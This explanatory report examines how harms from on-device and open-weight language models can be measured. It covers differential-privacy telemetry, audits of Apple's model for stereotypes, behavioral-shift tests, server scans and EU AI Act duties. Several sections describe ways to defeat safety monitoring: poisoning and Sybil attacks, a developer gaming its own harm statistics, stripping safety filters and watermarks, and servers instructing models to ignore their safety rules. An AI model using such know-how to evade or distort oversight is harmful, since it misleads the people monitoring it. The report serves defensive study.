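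Raising ε helps protect counts from manipulation, but *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on averages and variances that work better when ε is large. A company that collected severity scores instead of yes-or-no answers could face this problem. Later papers extend poisoning attacks to rankings (*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, 2025) and to statistics about networks (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols*, 2026).

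### False complaints

User reports have a similar weakness, because any correction for missing reports also multiplies the false ones. In the earlier example, a feature harmed 10,000 people and the company received 40 reports. If the company somehow knew that 0.4 percent of harmed users report, it would count each report as 250 people. Forty coordinated false reports would then add 10,000 people to the estimate.

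Comparisons between groups are just as easy to manipulate when reports are few. In the earlier example, Spanish speakers sent 17.5 percent of reports, and the company concluded that they suffer at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. If that was seven reports out of 40, adding seven false reports in Spanish would raise the figure to 2.4.

A report with a transcript is harder to fake than a bare complaint. The developer has the model, so an engineer can run the same prompt on the same version, or calculate how likely the model was to produce the reported words. An invented answer would often be improbable. These checks take time, though, and a large number of false reports could keep engineers from reaching the real ones. The checks also can't expose someone who deliberately coaxed the model into a bad answer and didn't mention it in the explanation.

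One reproducible report shows that the model can fail in a particular way, whatever the sender's motive. Coordinated complaints distort estimates of how common a failure is much more than evidence that it can happen.

### Distorting a total or isolating a person

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. Outsiders can do this to distort a total. The company can also do it to isolate one real user's answer, by grouping that user with fake ones and subtracting the fake answers from the total. Differential privacy protects the real user's answer but doesn't prevent fake participants from distorting the total.

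Suppose a company adds up yes-or-no answers, counted as 1 or 0, from Ana's phone and 999 fake phones. Adding the full noise for ε = 1 to the total hides Ana's answer. But if a rival controls the fake phones and makes them all send "yes", the total is too high by 999, and noise of about 1.4 does not correct this.

Even the protection against isolation depends on who adds the noise. In some systems, each phone adds only a small share, on the assumption that the others will add theirs. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how a malicious server training a shared model can exploit this by selecting the target together with devices it controls. Those devices can leave out their shares of the noise, as *Dealing Doubt* (2024) explains. With 1,000 participants, Ana's share would typically be about 0.04, far too little to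 hide the difference between 0 and 1.

Some systems hide who sent each answer by shuffling all users' noisy answers before the company sees them. This protection also weakens if some users collude with the company. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) reports that in ordinary shuffling protocols, ε can rise from about 1 to 8 when 10 percent of users collude with the data collector. Users can't easily find out how many others are colluding, so they don't know their actual ε.

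A minimum group size doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a company can fill the group with fake members. *STAR* (2021) describes a system that reveals a value only if enough people send it, and calls such attacks an unavoidable consequence of any threshold system. The system limits the period in which attacks can happen instead of trying to prevent them.

In Google's paper on the Recorder system, Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their key service doesn't stop someone from injecting Sybil inputs (fake uploads), and write that verifiable differential privacy addresses them. Verifiable differential privacy does prevent Google from using fake uploads to isolate a person, but a rival could still change the results by uploading thousands of invented transcripts.

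### Can a phone prove that it is honest?

The most effective defense against amplified lies is to add the noise somewhere other than the phone. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) proposes a system in which a trusted processor adds it. Fake users can then lie only about their data, so a false "yes" counts as only one person's answer. However, users have to trust the processor, and attackers have repeatedly broken such hardware.

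Secure aggregation also avoids amplification, as long as phones prove that their hidden answers are within the allowed range. In a test with five servers, Prio's proofs and other protections made processing 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, compared with 267 times slower for an older kind of proof. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, the user's device needed 26 milliseconds of computation. This overhead is small enough that a company has little reason to leave the proofs out.

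A proof that a reported value is within an allowed range can't detect a false value inside that range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars that report their speed, where the servers can reject a report of 100,000 km/h but not a false report of 60 km/h.

If the phone has to add the noise itself, it can prove that it did so correctly. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) describes a protocol in which the phone first locks in its answer and some random numbers without revealing them. The server then sends random numbers of its own. The phone combines the two sets to produce its noisy answer and proves that it followed this procedure, so it can't choose the noise or keep redrawing it to get a particular result. The average delay was under half a second per device, although this estimate combines computation times measured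 on server hardware with a modeled network.

The phone can still read its noisy answer and withhold it. Suppose a fake phone locks in "yes" and sends its answer only if the noise leaves it unchanged. At ε = 1 this happens 73 percent of the time, so the phone counts as 1.16 people on average instead of 1.58. An earlier system prevents this by hiding the noisy answer from the phone, but it needs almost 24 minutes of user-side computation for one yes-or-no answer. The proofs of Sun and colleagues help more when there are many categories. For three of the four methods they studied, the proofs reduce the worst-case error from an attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of categories.

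None of these proofs limits how many phones one attacker can pretend to have. WhatsApp's anonymous credentials, which only real copies of the app should have, make it harder to invent participants, but someone with a hundred real accounts may be able to get a hundred credentials. The app also limits how much it takes part each day, which protects honest users' batteries and privacy, but a modified app could ignore this limit because only the phone enforces it. The server could enforce a limit by giving each device a fixed number of single-use credentials a day. It would have to recognize devices when it issued the credentials, though not when they sent their answers.

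Device attestation goes further by requiring the phone's own hardware to attest that its software is approved and unmodified, which should stop fake answers from skipping the noise. Cheu, Smith and Ullman suggest software attestation for this purpose. A strict check also excludes people who have modified their phones or installed another operating system. Suppose 3 percent of devices fail the check and have a harm rate of 1 percent, while the rate on all other devices is 0.1 percent. Excluding them lowers the measured rate from 0.127 to 0.1 percent. That undercount is worth accepting if the company expects 1 percent of its participants to be fake, but without an attack, the check's only effect is that the company misses real harm.

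Attestation confirms what software is running but not why the user is running it. A rival could buy genuine phones and prompt the model until it produced harmful answers. The phones would pass every check and the classifier would flag the answers correctly, but the count of flagged answers would overstate how often ordinary users encounter harmful answers.

### Looking for fakes in the data

A company can also search the answers for signs of an attack. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which each phone sends a string of noisy bits. The number of ones varies naturally among honest phones, while simple fakes all send the expected number. Their test for this difference had an F1 score of about 0.8 in most cases, compared with about 0.3 for an earlier test. They also designed a stealthier attack that copies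 the natural variation, which makes individual fakes hard to identify.

A fallback is to check whether the overall result is plausible. If the estimated counts of the common items add up to more than the number of users, someone has probably inflated them. In the paper's experiments, this check detected attacks with 100 percent accuracy in almost all settings. It is much less useful for a yes-or-no question, because the two estimates always add up to the number of users. The check could then detect an attack only if it pushed the estimated rate below zero or above 100 percent. Adding 1.6 percentage points to a small rate would do neither.

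The test for individual fakes also fails when each phone sends a single value, because there is no pattern to examine. Li and colleagues note that someone who follows the protocol but sends false data behaves exactly like an honest user. Removing suspected attackers and repeating the survey doesn't reliably help either. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) points out that attackers can behave honestly in the first round and lie in the second.

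Outlier tests may discard the cases of harm that the company most needs to find. A phone with 30 flagged conversations in a week might belong to an attacker, or to someone whose delusions the model has been reinforcing.

Comparing the count with a separate source is often more useful. Suppose fake phones make it appear that a model harmed 1.6 percent of users in a week. At that rate, the company would expect about 16 cases in a paid panel of 1,000 representative users, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 10 million. To make the two sources agree, the attacker would also have to corrupt the panel, which is much harder when the company recruits its members by address.

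A panel this small can't check how common a rare harm is. If fakes made a rate of 1 in 10,000 look like 5 in 10,000, the panel would probably contain no cases at either rate. User reports and laboratory tests could show whether the failure exists, but not whether it had become five times as common.

### When the developer chooses the measure

A developer can make its model look safer without using fake phones. If each user receives 50 outputs a week and one output in 10,000 is harmful, the developer can report "0.01 percent of outputs" instead of "one user in 200 each week", although both are true. It can also set a classifier's threshold so high that most harmful outputs go undetected, then report only the flagged ones.

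The developer can also exploit noise in the estimates to understate the rate of harmful behavior. With a million phones at ε = 1, each weekly estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.2 percent and the developer publishes only the lowest of 20 weekly estimates, the published figure will average about 0.02 percent.

Privacy technology does little to prevent a developer from manipulating the results. Prio keeps users' answers private if at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if all of them are. A developer that ran one of the servers could change the published count by altering its part of the sum. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, who designed Prio, chose not to defend against dishonest servers because doing so would weaken privacy and slow the system.

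Cheu and colleagues explain that outsiders can check the noise Google's system adds for privacy, but not the question put to the language model, because the public access policy leaves that question out. If Google published a low rate of bad summaries, outsiders could verify that the rate protected users' privacy without knowing what the model had counted as bad.

Developers could prevent much of this manipulation by publishing the question, classifier version, threshold and group of users before collecting any data. But people misusing the model would also learn what the developer was looking for. To avoid this, the developer could post only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan to a public log, then publish the plan with the result. Outsiders could check that the plan matched its fingerprint, and count the fingerprints for which no result was ever published.

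## What can be learned when devices send nothing back?

Researchers can still test their own copy of a model when users' devices send nothing back. Phones of the same type with the same software run the same base model, so a fault that appears on one test phone probably exists on millions of others. These tests need no data from users, so nobody can distort them with fake reports.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

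The nonprofit AI Forensics tested Apple's on-device model this way and published the results in February 2026. Its researchers built an app with Apple's Foundation Models framework and had it summarize thousands of texts.

The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a test that used 200 fictitious news stories, each mentioning a person's ethnicity. Each story had four versions, and the model summarized every version ten times. The model kept the person's ethnicity in 53 percent of summaries when the person was White, 64 percent when Black, 86 percent when Hispanic and 89 percent when Asian. Users could hardly have reported this bias, because each summary can be accurate by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

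The researchers also built more than 70,000 workplace scenarios, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. According to AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people in 77 percent of cases, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as assigning "she" to the nurse. About 52 percent of the summaries therefore contained a stereotyped claim that wasn't in the original text.

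Another 900 ambiguous scenarios covered other social characteristics, including religion, age and disability. Apple's model made unsupported associations in 15 percent of cases, and 72 percent of these matched a stereotype. For example, it linked a Syrian student to terrorism. Google's open-weight Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, made unsupported associations in 6 percent of cases, and 59 percent of those matched a stereotype. Apple's model therefore made these stereotyped associations about three times as often (10.8 against 3.5 percent of cases), so its small size can't be the whole explanation.

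The difference between 72 and 59 percent is weaker evidence. If the researchers summarized each of the 900 scenarios once, Gemma invented only about 54 associations. A random choice between two people would match the stereotype about half the time, and with so few associations, a 59 percent match could be due to chance.

The audit shows that the model tends to stereotype in constructed cases, but it doesn't show how often real users encounter this. AppleInsider quotes AI Forensics' caution that the scenarios are "not naturalistic notifications" and considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research. If one real message in 1,000 contained such an ambiguity and the model treated it the same way, about one summary in 2,000 would make a stereotyped claim. If only one message in 100,000 did, the figure would be one in 200,000. The audit can't establish which figure is closer, because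 the messages stay on users' phones and nobody knows how often people write ones like these.

The audit also can't confirm that Apple's own summaries behave the same way. Apple (2025) describes the model in the framework as the one "at the core of Apple Intelligence", but Apple also fine-tunes adapters for particular features and scans their inputs and outputs. These additions could reduce or worsen the bias. The result applies more directly to other companies' apps that use the framework without an adapter.

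### Has the model changed since the last test?

An audit describes one version of a model, and Apple has since announced a successor to the one AI Forensics tested. Apple reports that its graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3 percent. The graders judged qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following, so the result doesn't show whether the new model stereotypes less.

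Repeating a full audit after every update is expensive. A cheaper check, called behavioral shift auditing, tests whether a modified model behaves differently from a baseline. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both models the same prompts and score each output from 0 to 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. The auditor then bets imaginary money that the two sets of scores differ. Starting with $1, the auditor's wealth changes after each prompt:

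new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) ÷ e^τ

Here *b* is the score of the baseline's output and *b′* that of the modified model's output. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of the baseline, and τ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. With τ = 0, the test checks for any change.

If the models behave alike, φ(*b*) and φ(*b′*) are equal on average, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The auditor's wealth then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor can check it after every prompt and raise an alarm at $20 with no more than that risk of a false alarm. If the models differ so much that φ(*b*) exceeds φ(*b′*) by 0.3 every time, 12 prompts are enough to raise the alarm.

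Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight models and compared the modified models with the originals. With up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected almost 80 percent of changes even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 4 percent. In another experiment, the most toxic version of Llama 3 was one that the researchers had fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests. An app developer who trains an adapter for an innocent purpose could therefore make a model more harmful by accident.

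An auditor could use this test on a phone by saving the old model's answers before installing an update. But the test can detect only the behavior that the auditor scores, and it misses faults that both versions share. Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for backdoors, which are harmful behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an update makes a model give dangerous advice once in 10,000 outputs, an auditor who tries 500 prompts has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing it.

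Some settings can also hide a change in a model's behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. One of the models could reason before answering. Its answers seemed unaffected with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but they became steadily worse with reasoning off as the harmful share grew. An auditor should test both settings, because an app on a phone may turn reasoning off to save time and energy.

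### Conversations that users donate

Users can choose to give researchers their real conversations, which tests on constructed prompts can't replace. Data donation has mainly involved hosted chatbots, where the company stores a history that the user can request. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT histories through their right of access under European data protection law and donated them. The paper describes files that include the model used and the responses users had rated, which could help researchers trace a failure to a particular version.

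Donations can produce a lot of evidence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a harmful answer, the dataset would include about 20 such conversations. But a harm that affected only one person in 10,000 would probably be missing.

People who donate their chat histories are unlikely to be typical users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), a study of paid survey workers, drew on an earlier project in which only 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. When the researchers contacted the 767 again, they obtained histories from 425. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats were more likely to be single and had used chatbots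 longer than those who didn't donate. They also disclosed more about themselves, although privacy worries might be expected to keep people with sensitive conversations out of a sample. People with lower well-being were also more likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured.

Donated conversations also remain sensitive after researchers remove names. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses histories from the same four countries to study what anonymized conversations still reveal about the people who wrote them.

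On-device models may leave no history to donate. AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs, and a notification summary disappears when the user dismisses it. A donation study would need an app or operating system to save outputs on volunteers' phones, where they could review them before sharing. The software would also have to save the original messages, which usually belong partly to someone else.

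### Why open weights leave no channel

Someone who donates outputs from an open-weight model has to identify which version produced them, and the developer may never have seen that version. Weights can't send anything by themselves because a separate program has to run them. Google could publish a program that runs Gemma and reports harmful outputs, but a user could delete the reporting code or load the weights into a different program.

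*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can trivially disable safety tools outside a model, such as filters. They can disable telemetry just as easily. Both could still help with accidental failures, since many users would leave them on.

The developer also can't force anyone to install a fix. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correction works only if downstream developers adopt it. Even one who wants the fix may have to repeat months of fine-tuning on the new base model.

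In November 2026, the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI published a framework that recommends looking for indirect signals when devices send nothing back. According to the framework, these signals "do not close the visibility gap" but can reveal types of misuse. Each signal's usefulness depends on how close it comes to an actual harmful output.

Developers can learn more by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. A developer that hosts the model during this period can observe how people use it, but can no longer do so once people run it themselves. Early testers may also behave differently from later users.

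### Downloads and derivatives

Model hubs such as Hugging Face, where people share and download weights, publish download counts and often list the models derived from an original. These figures help a developer decide where to look, because a fault in a model with a million downloads and 500 derivatives is probably more urgent than one in a model nobody uses.

The counts don't show what people do with their copies. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. That is evidence of demand for such models, but people may want them for fiction or security research as well as for crime. The counts also omit copies that people exchange privately.

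Testing the derivatives provides stronger evidence. Researchers can download a popular variant, compare it with the original using a behavioral shift test, and look for new harms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, which detected fine-tuning within the first pass over 500 training examples. It also detected harmless training, so a positive result shows that someone changed the model but doesn't show that the change made it dangerous.

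Testing every variant would be difficult. Researchers who ran a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on all 100,000 variants of Gemma could expect up to 5,000 false alarms even if no variant had changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the share of false discoveries when searching a wide range of prompts for differences, and the same precaution would make sense when testing many models. Casper and colleagues add that hubs may receive thousands of new models a day and already struggle to find those that break their rules.

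Some uploaders don't disclose which model they started from, so researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a whole hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons. These methods are also less reliable for models that combine several parents. Where they work, they could help a developer find variants that may have inherited a fault and warn their publishers.

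### Misuse on hosted services

Companies that host comparable models can see some of the misuse that developers of open-weight models miss. If a hosted provider finds people using its model to write a new kind of phishing message, the developer of a similar open-weight model can test whether its own model would help. Tse and colleagues recommend this approach, along with shared early-warning systems.

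The rate of misuse on a hosted service doesn't reveal the rate elsewhere. Hosted providers can read prompts and close accounts, which gives the most cautious offenders a reason to run a model locally. A hosted service also blocks some requests, so its logs may show the first attempt at a crime but not how someone with an unrestricted model would continue.

Hosted use reveals more about accidental failures, especially if the developer hosts the same weights that others download. If the hosted model often invents a drug dose, local copies will probably do so too. But people who run models locally usually compress them to save memory. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study of exposed servers, found that 72 percent of the observed compression formats used 4-bit numbers and 19 percent used 16-bit numbers. A developer should test compressed copies before assuming that a fault on its own servers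 also affects people's laptops.

### Scans of exposed servers

For *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. A scanner can then find out which models it has and what they can do.

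SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and more than 48 percent of the servers advertised the ability to call tools. At least 201 had standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only instructions that the servers revealed. Scans like this give developers some information about models in use that download counts can't.

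The scan found models that could be used for harm, but it did not observe harmful use. A Reuters report on the study, published in Carrier Management (2026), lists potential uses such as fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material. A list of installed models doesn't include users' prompts or the models' answers. Researchers could send their own prompts, but they would be using a stranger's computer and would learn only how the model responds to those prompts.

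Even the list of models on a server may not reflect the owner's choices, because a stranger may have put an unsafe model there. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8 percent of the open Ollama servers it scanned in November 2026. On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded models from a bare internet address.

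Scan totals also depend heavily on what researchers count and for how long. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) searched for services that used any of 15 programs. In *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, Paganini (2026) reported a count by the company Mysterium VPN.

| Source | What the scan counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Public services using 15 programs | 320,102 |
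| SentinelLABS | Ollama servers seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints, reported in September 2026 | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers scanned on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These totals don't show a trend. SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared during almost ten months, and it saw 36 percent of them only once. Repeated scans using the same method would be more useful. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63 percent more exposed AI-related infrastructure than nine months earlier. That increase could come from more AI use or more careless settings, and neither would show that harmful outputs became more common.

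Scans miss phones and properly configured laptops, which make up most of the devices that matter for on-device inference. They may also miss the most careful offenders, who have good reason not to leave a server open.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer can try to recognize a model's outputs instead of searching for the model itself. A text watermark makes certain words more likely, in a hidden pattern that a detector can find later. If a harmful text appeared online, the watermark could link it to a particular model. However, many watermarks are added by the program that chooses each word, and anyone running the model can switch to a program that doesn't add one.

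Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, including compression, fine-tuning and merging with other models, can make current versions of these watermarks undetectable. Many people compress models to fit them on ordinary hardware, so users could erase a watermark without knowing it existed.

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its text. For example, a developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then put that question to a suspicious model on a website. This could reveal that a company has built an unsafe service on the developer's weights. The method doesn't work for a model on someone's laptop, because the developer can't ask it anything.

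Neither method detects harm. A watermark appears in harmless text too, so someone has to find the harmful text first. Developers also rarely report using these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of ways to trace a model's origin in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The developers may have used such methods without documenting them.

### Harmful content in circulation

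The most direct evidence of misuse is the harmful content itself. Child protection investigators, for example, may find synthetic abuse images and trace them to the tools that produced them. Casper and colleagues, citing several investigations, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material. Download counts could not establish this finding, which gives developers a strong reason to remove abuse images from training data before releasing another model.

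This evidence arrives after the harm, and it overrepresents content that people share and that investigators look for. If a local chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medicine, there may be nothing for an investigator to find. Even when harmful text circulates, many models could have written it. Investigators also can't calculate a rate of misuse from the number of images they find, because one person can make thousands and an unknown number are missed.

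### More people can look for flaws

Open weights reduce what the developer can see but let many more people examine the model. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers, regulators and app developers can all test it with the same tools attackers would use. Casper and colleagues cite the safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model.

Researchers with access to the weights can also find problems that don't show in a model's outputs. In Kaplan's experiment, the reasoning model's answers seemed unaffected by harmful training, but measurements of its internal activations showed a steady change. AI Forensics tested Apple's model through an interface for apps, which is enough to compare summaries but not to measure activations.

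More access doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. Tse and colleagues caution that the benefit of access depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. According to Casper and colleagues, some developers of open-weight models also discourage scrutiny by failing to protect good-faith researchers from legal action or by restricting safety tests in their terms. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, who may be able to exploit it in old copies for years.

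Still, publishing a flaw lets people protect themselves without waiting for the developer. A clinic that runs an old copy of Gemma can test it for a known error in medication advice and stop using it that day, even if Google doesn't know that the clinic has a copy.

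## Does the law demand monitoring that privacy law restricts?

European law requires companies to monitor some AI systems after release and restricts what they may read from a user's phone. These rules seldom conflict, because the monitoring duties cover few on-device models and let companies choose how to monitor. New laws in California and New York require reports of certain AI incidents, but they apply only to models far larger than those that run on phones.

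### What must the maker of a high-risk system monitor?

The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duty on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It can also be high-risk because it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or emergency medical triage.

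An ordinary phone assistant probably belongs to neither group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system meant solely to assist users has no safety function, even inside a regulated product such as a phone. But the definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers people's health, so an assistant that gives medical advice could arguably qualify.

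The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" about performance throughout a system's lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data can come from deployers (people or organizations that use the system professionally) or from "other sources". Someone using their own phone privately is not a deployer, so the maker of a consumer assistant would depend entirely on other sources.

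Article 72 applies even to providers that can't observe how their systems are used, but it doesn't require them to log conversations. A provider could presumably comply by combining user reports, counts from users who opt in, a paid panel of users and tests on its own phones. Another article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but providers have to keep only the logs they control, which may not include logs that never leave the user's phone.

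Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring and incident reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. They apply to almost no systems until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start, on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already on sale by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If a phone's model updates in the background, its exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

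### When does a company know about an incident?

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
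- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Since July's amendment, they go to the EU's AI Office instead if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions that include medical devices.

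A hospital that notices a harmful error can therefore start the provider's 15-day deadline before the provider knows about the error. A private user isn't a deployer, so when one notices an error, the deadline starts only once the provider learns of it.

Article 73 doesn't specify how much a provider has to know to be "aware". A complaint with a transcript and a hospital letter is surely enough, but a noisy total is much harder to classify. If a sealed server counted 300 summaries that reversed a doctor's instructions, the provider would have good reason to think someone had been hurt, but it wouldn't know who or when, and might not know which country to report to. The law firm Hunton notes that a significant drop in accuracy can be a malfunction under the Commission's draft guidance. But a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The sensible reading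 is that the provider must investigate such a count, and that the deadline starts once it learns of an actual case.

By itself, a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a problem would give companies an incentive not to look for problems. Article 72 counteracts this for high-risk systems by requiring active monitoring. The Act has no similar requirement for ordinary assistants.

### Could Apple's model count as a systemic risk?

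The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models have duties such as publishing a summary of the training data, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists incident reporting only for models with "systemic risk". Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

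A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for an initial report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health, with 10 for a death. It also suggests ways to monitor a model that the provider can't watch directly, including user feedback, bug bounties, public forums and privacy-preserving logs. Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only formal harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

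AI Forensics, which found stereotypes in summaries written by Apple's on-device model, argues that the model is general-purpose and could pose a systemic risk because it reaches so many people. The Decoder reports the argument and adds that Apple has not signed the Code.

The first half of the argument is strong. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for counting a text-generating model as general-purpose. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. By that estimate, a model with 3 billion parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a modern small model. Apple also can't avoid the rules by keeping the model inside its own products, because building a model into a system on the market counts as placing the model on the market,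 according to Taylor Wessing.

The second half is much weaker. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act measures against the most advanced models. A model of this size that summarizes notifications is far less capable than those.

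The Commission can still designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Reach is one of several criteria, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Apple gives app developers direct access to its model, so it may well pass that mark. Designation on reach alone seems possible but unlikely, because the other criteria also matter and Apple could contest the decision.

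The Decoder also mentions a two-year transition period, which gives models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The transition could cover Apple's 2026 models only if they count as versions of the older model. If Apple trained them from scratch, the general-purpose duties probably apply to them already.

### Open-weight models

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license can skip some documentation duties, but not the systemic-risk duties. A company that publishes a very large model must therefore report serious incidents it learns of from users, researchers or the news.

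Most people who modify a model take on no such duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few of the people who made Gemma's 100,000 variants will have used close to that much.

A new ban deals with open releases more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. In explaining the ban, the European Union distinguishes providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, from those that release it openly. Providers that keep control might track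 and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. When someone reports that people have circumvented the safeguards, any provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. For example, the developer of an open-weight image model might have to publish a safer version.

### Does noisy telemetry need consent?

In most cases, the law does demand monitoring that privacy law restricts. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the article protects information whether or not it is personal data.

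Adding noise therefore doesn't remove the need for consent, because the rule applies when information leaves the phone, not when the company reads the result. In its final guidelines on Article 5(3), published in October 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers that a software maker gains access to information when it has the result of a local computation sent back. By this reasoning, a randomized "yes", a masked number for secure aggregation and a transcript encrypted for a trusted server all need consent. A harm classifier that only warns the user doesn't need consent, as long as its result stays on the phone.

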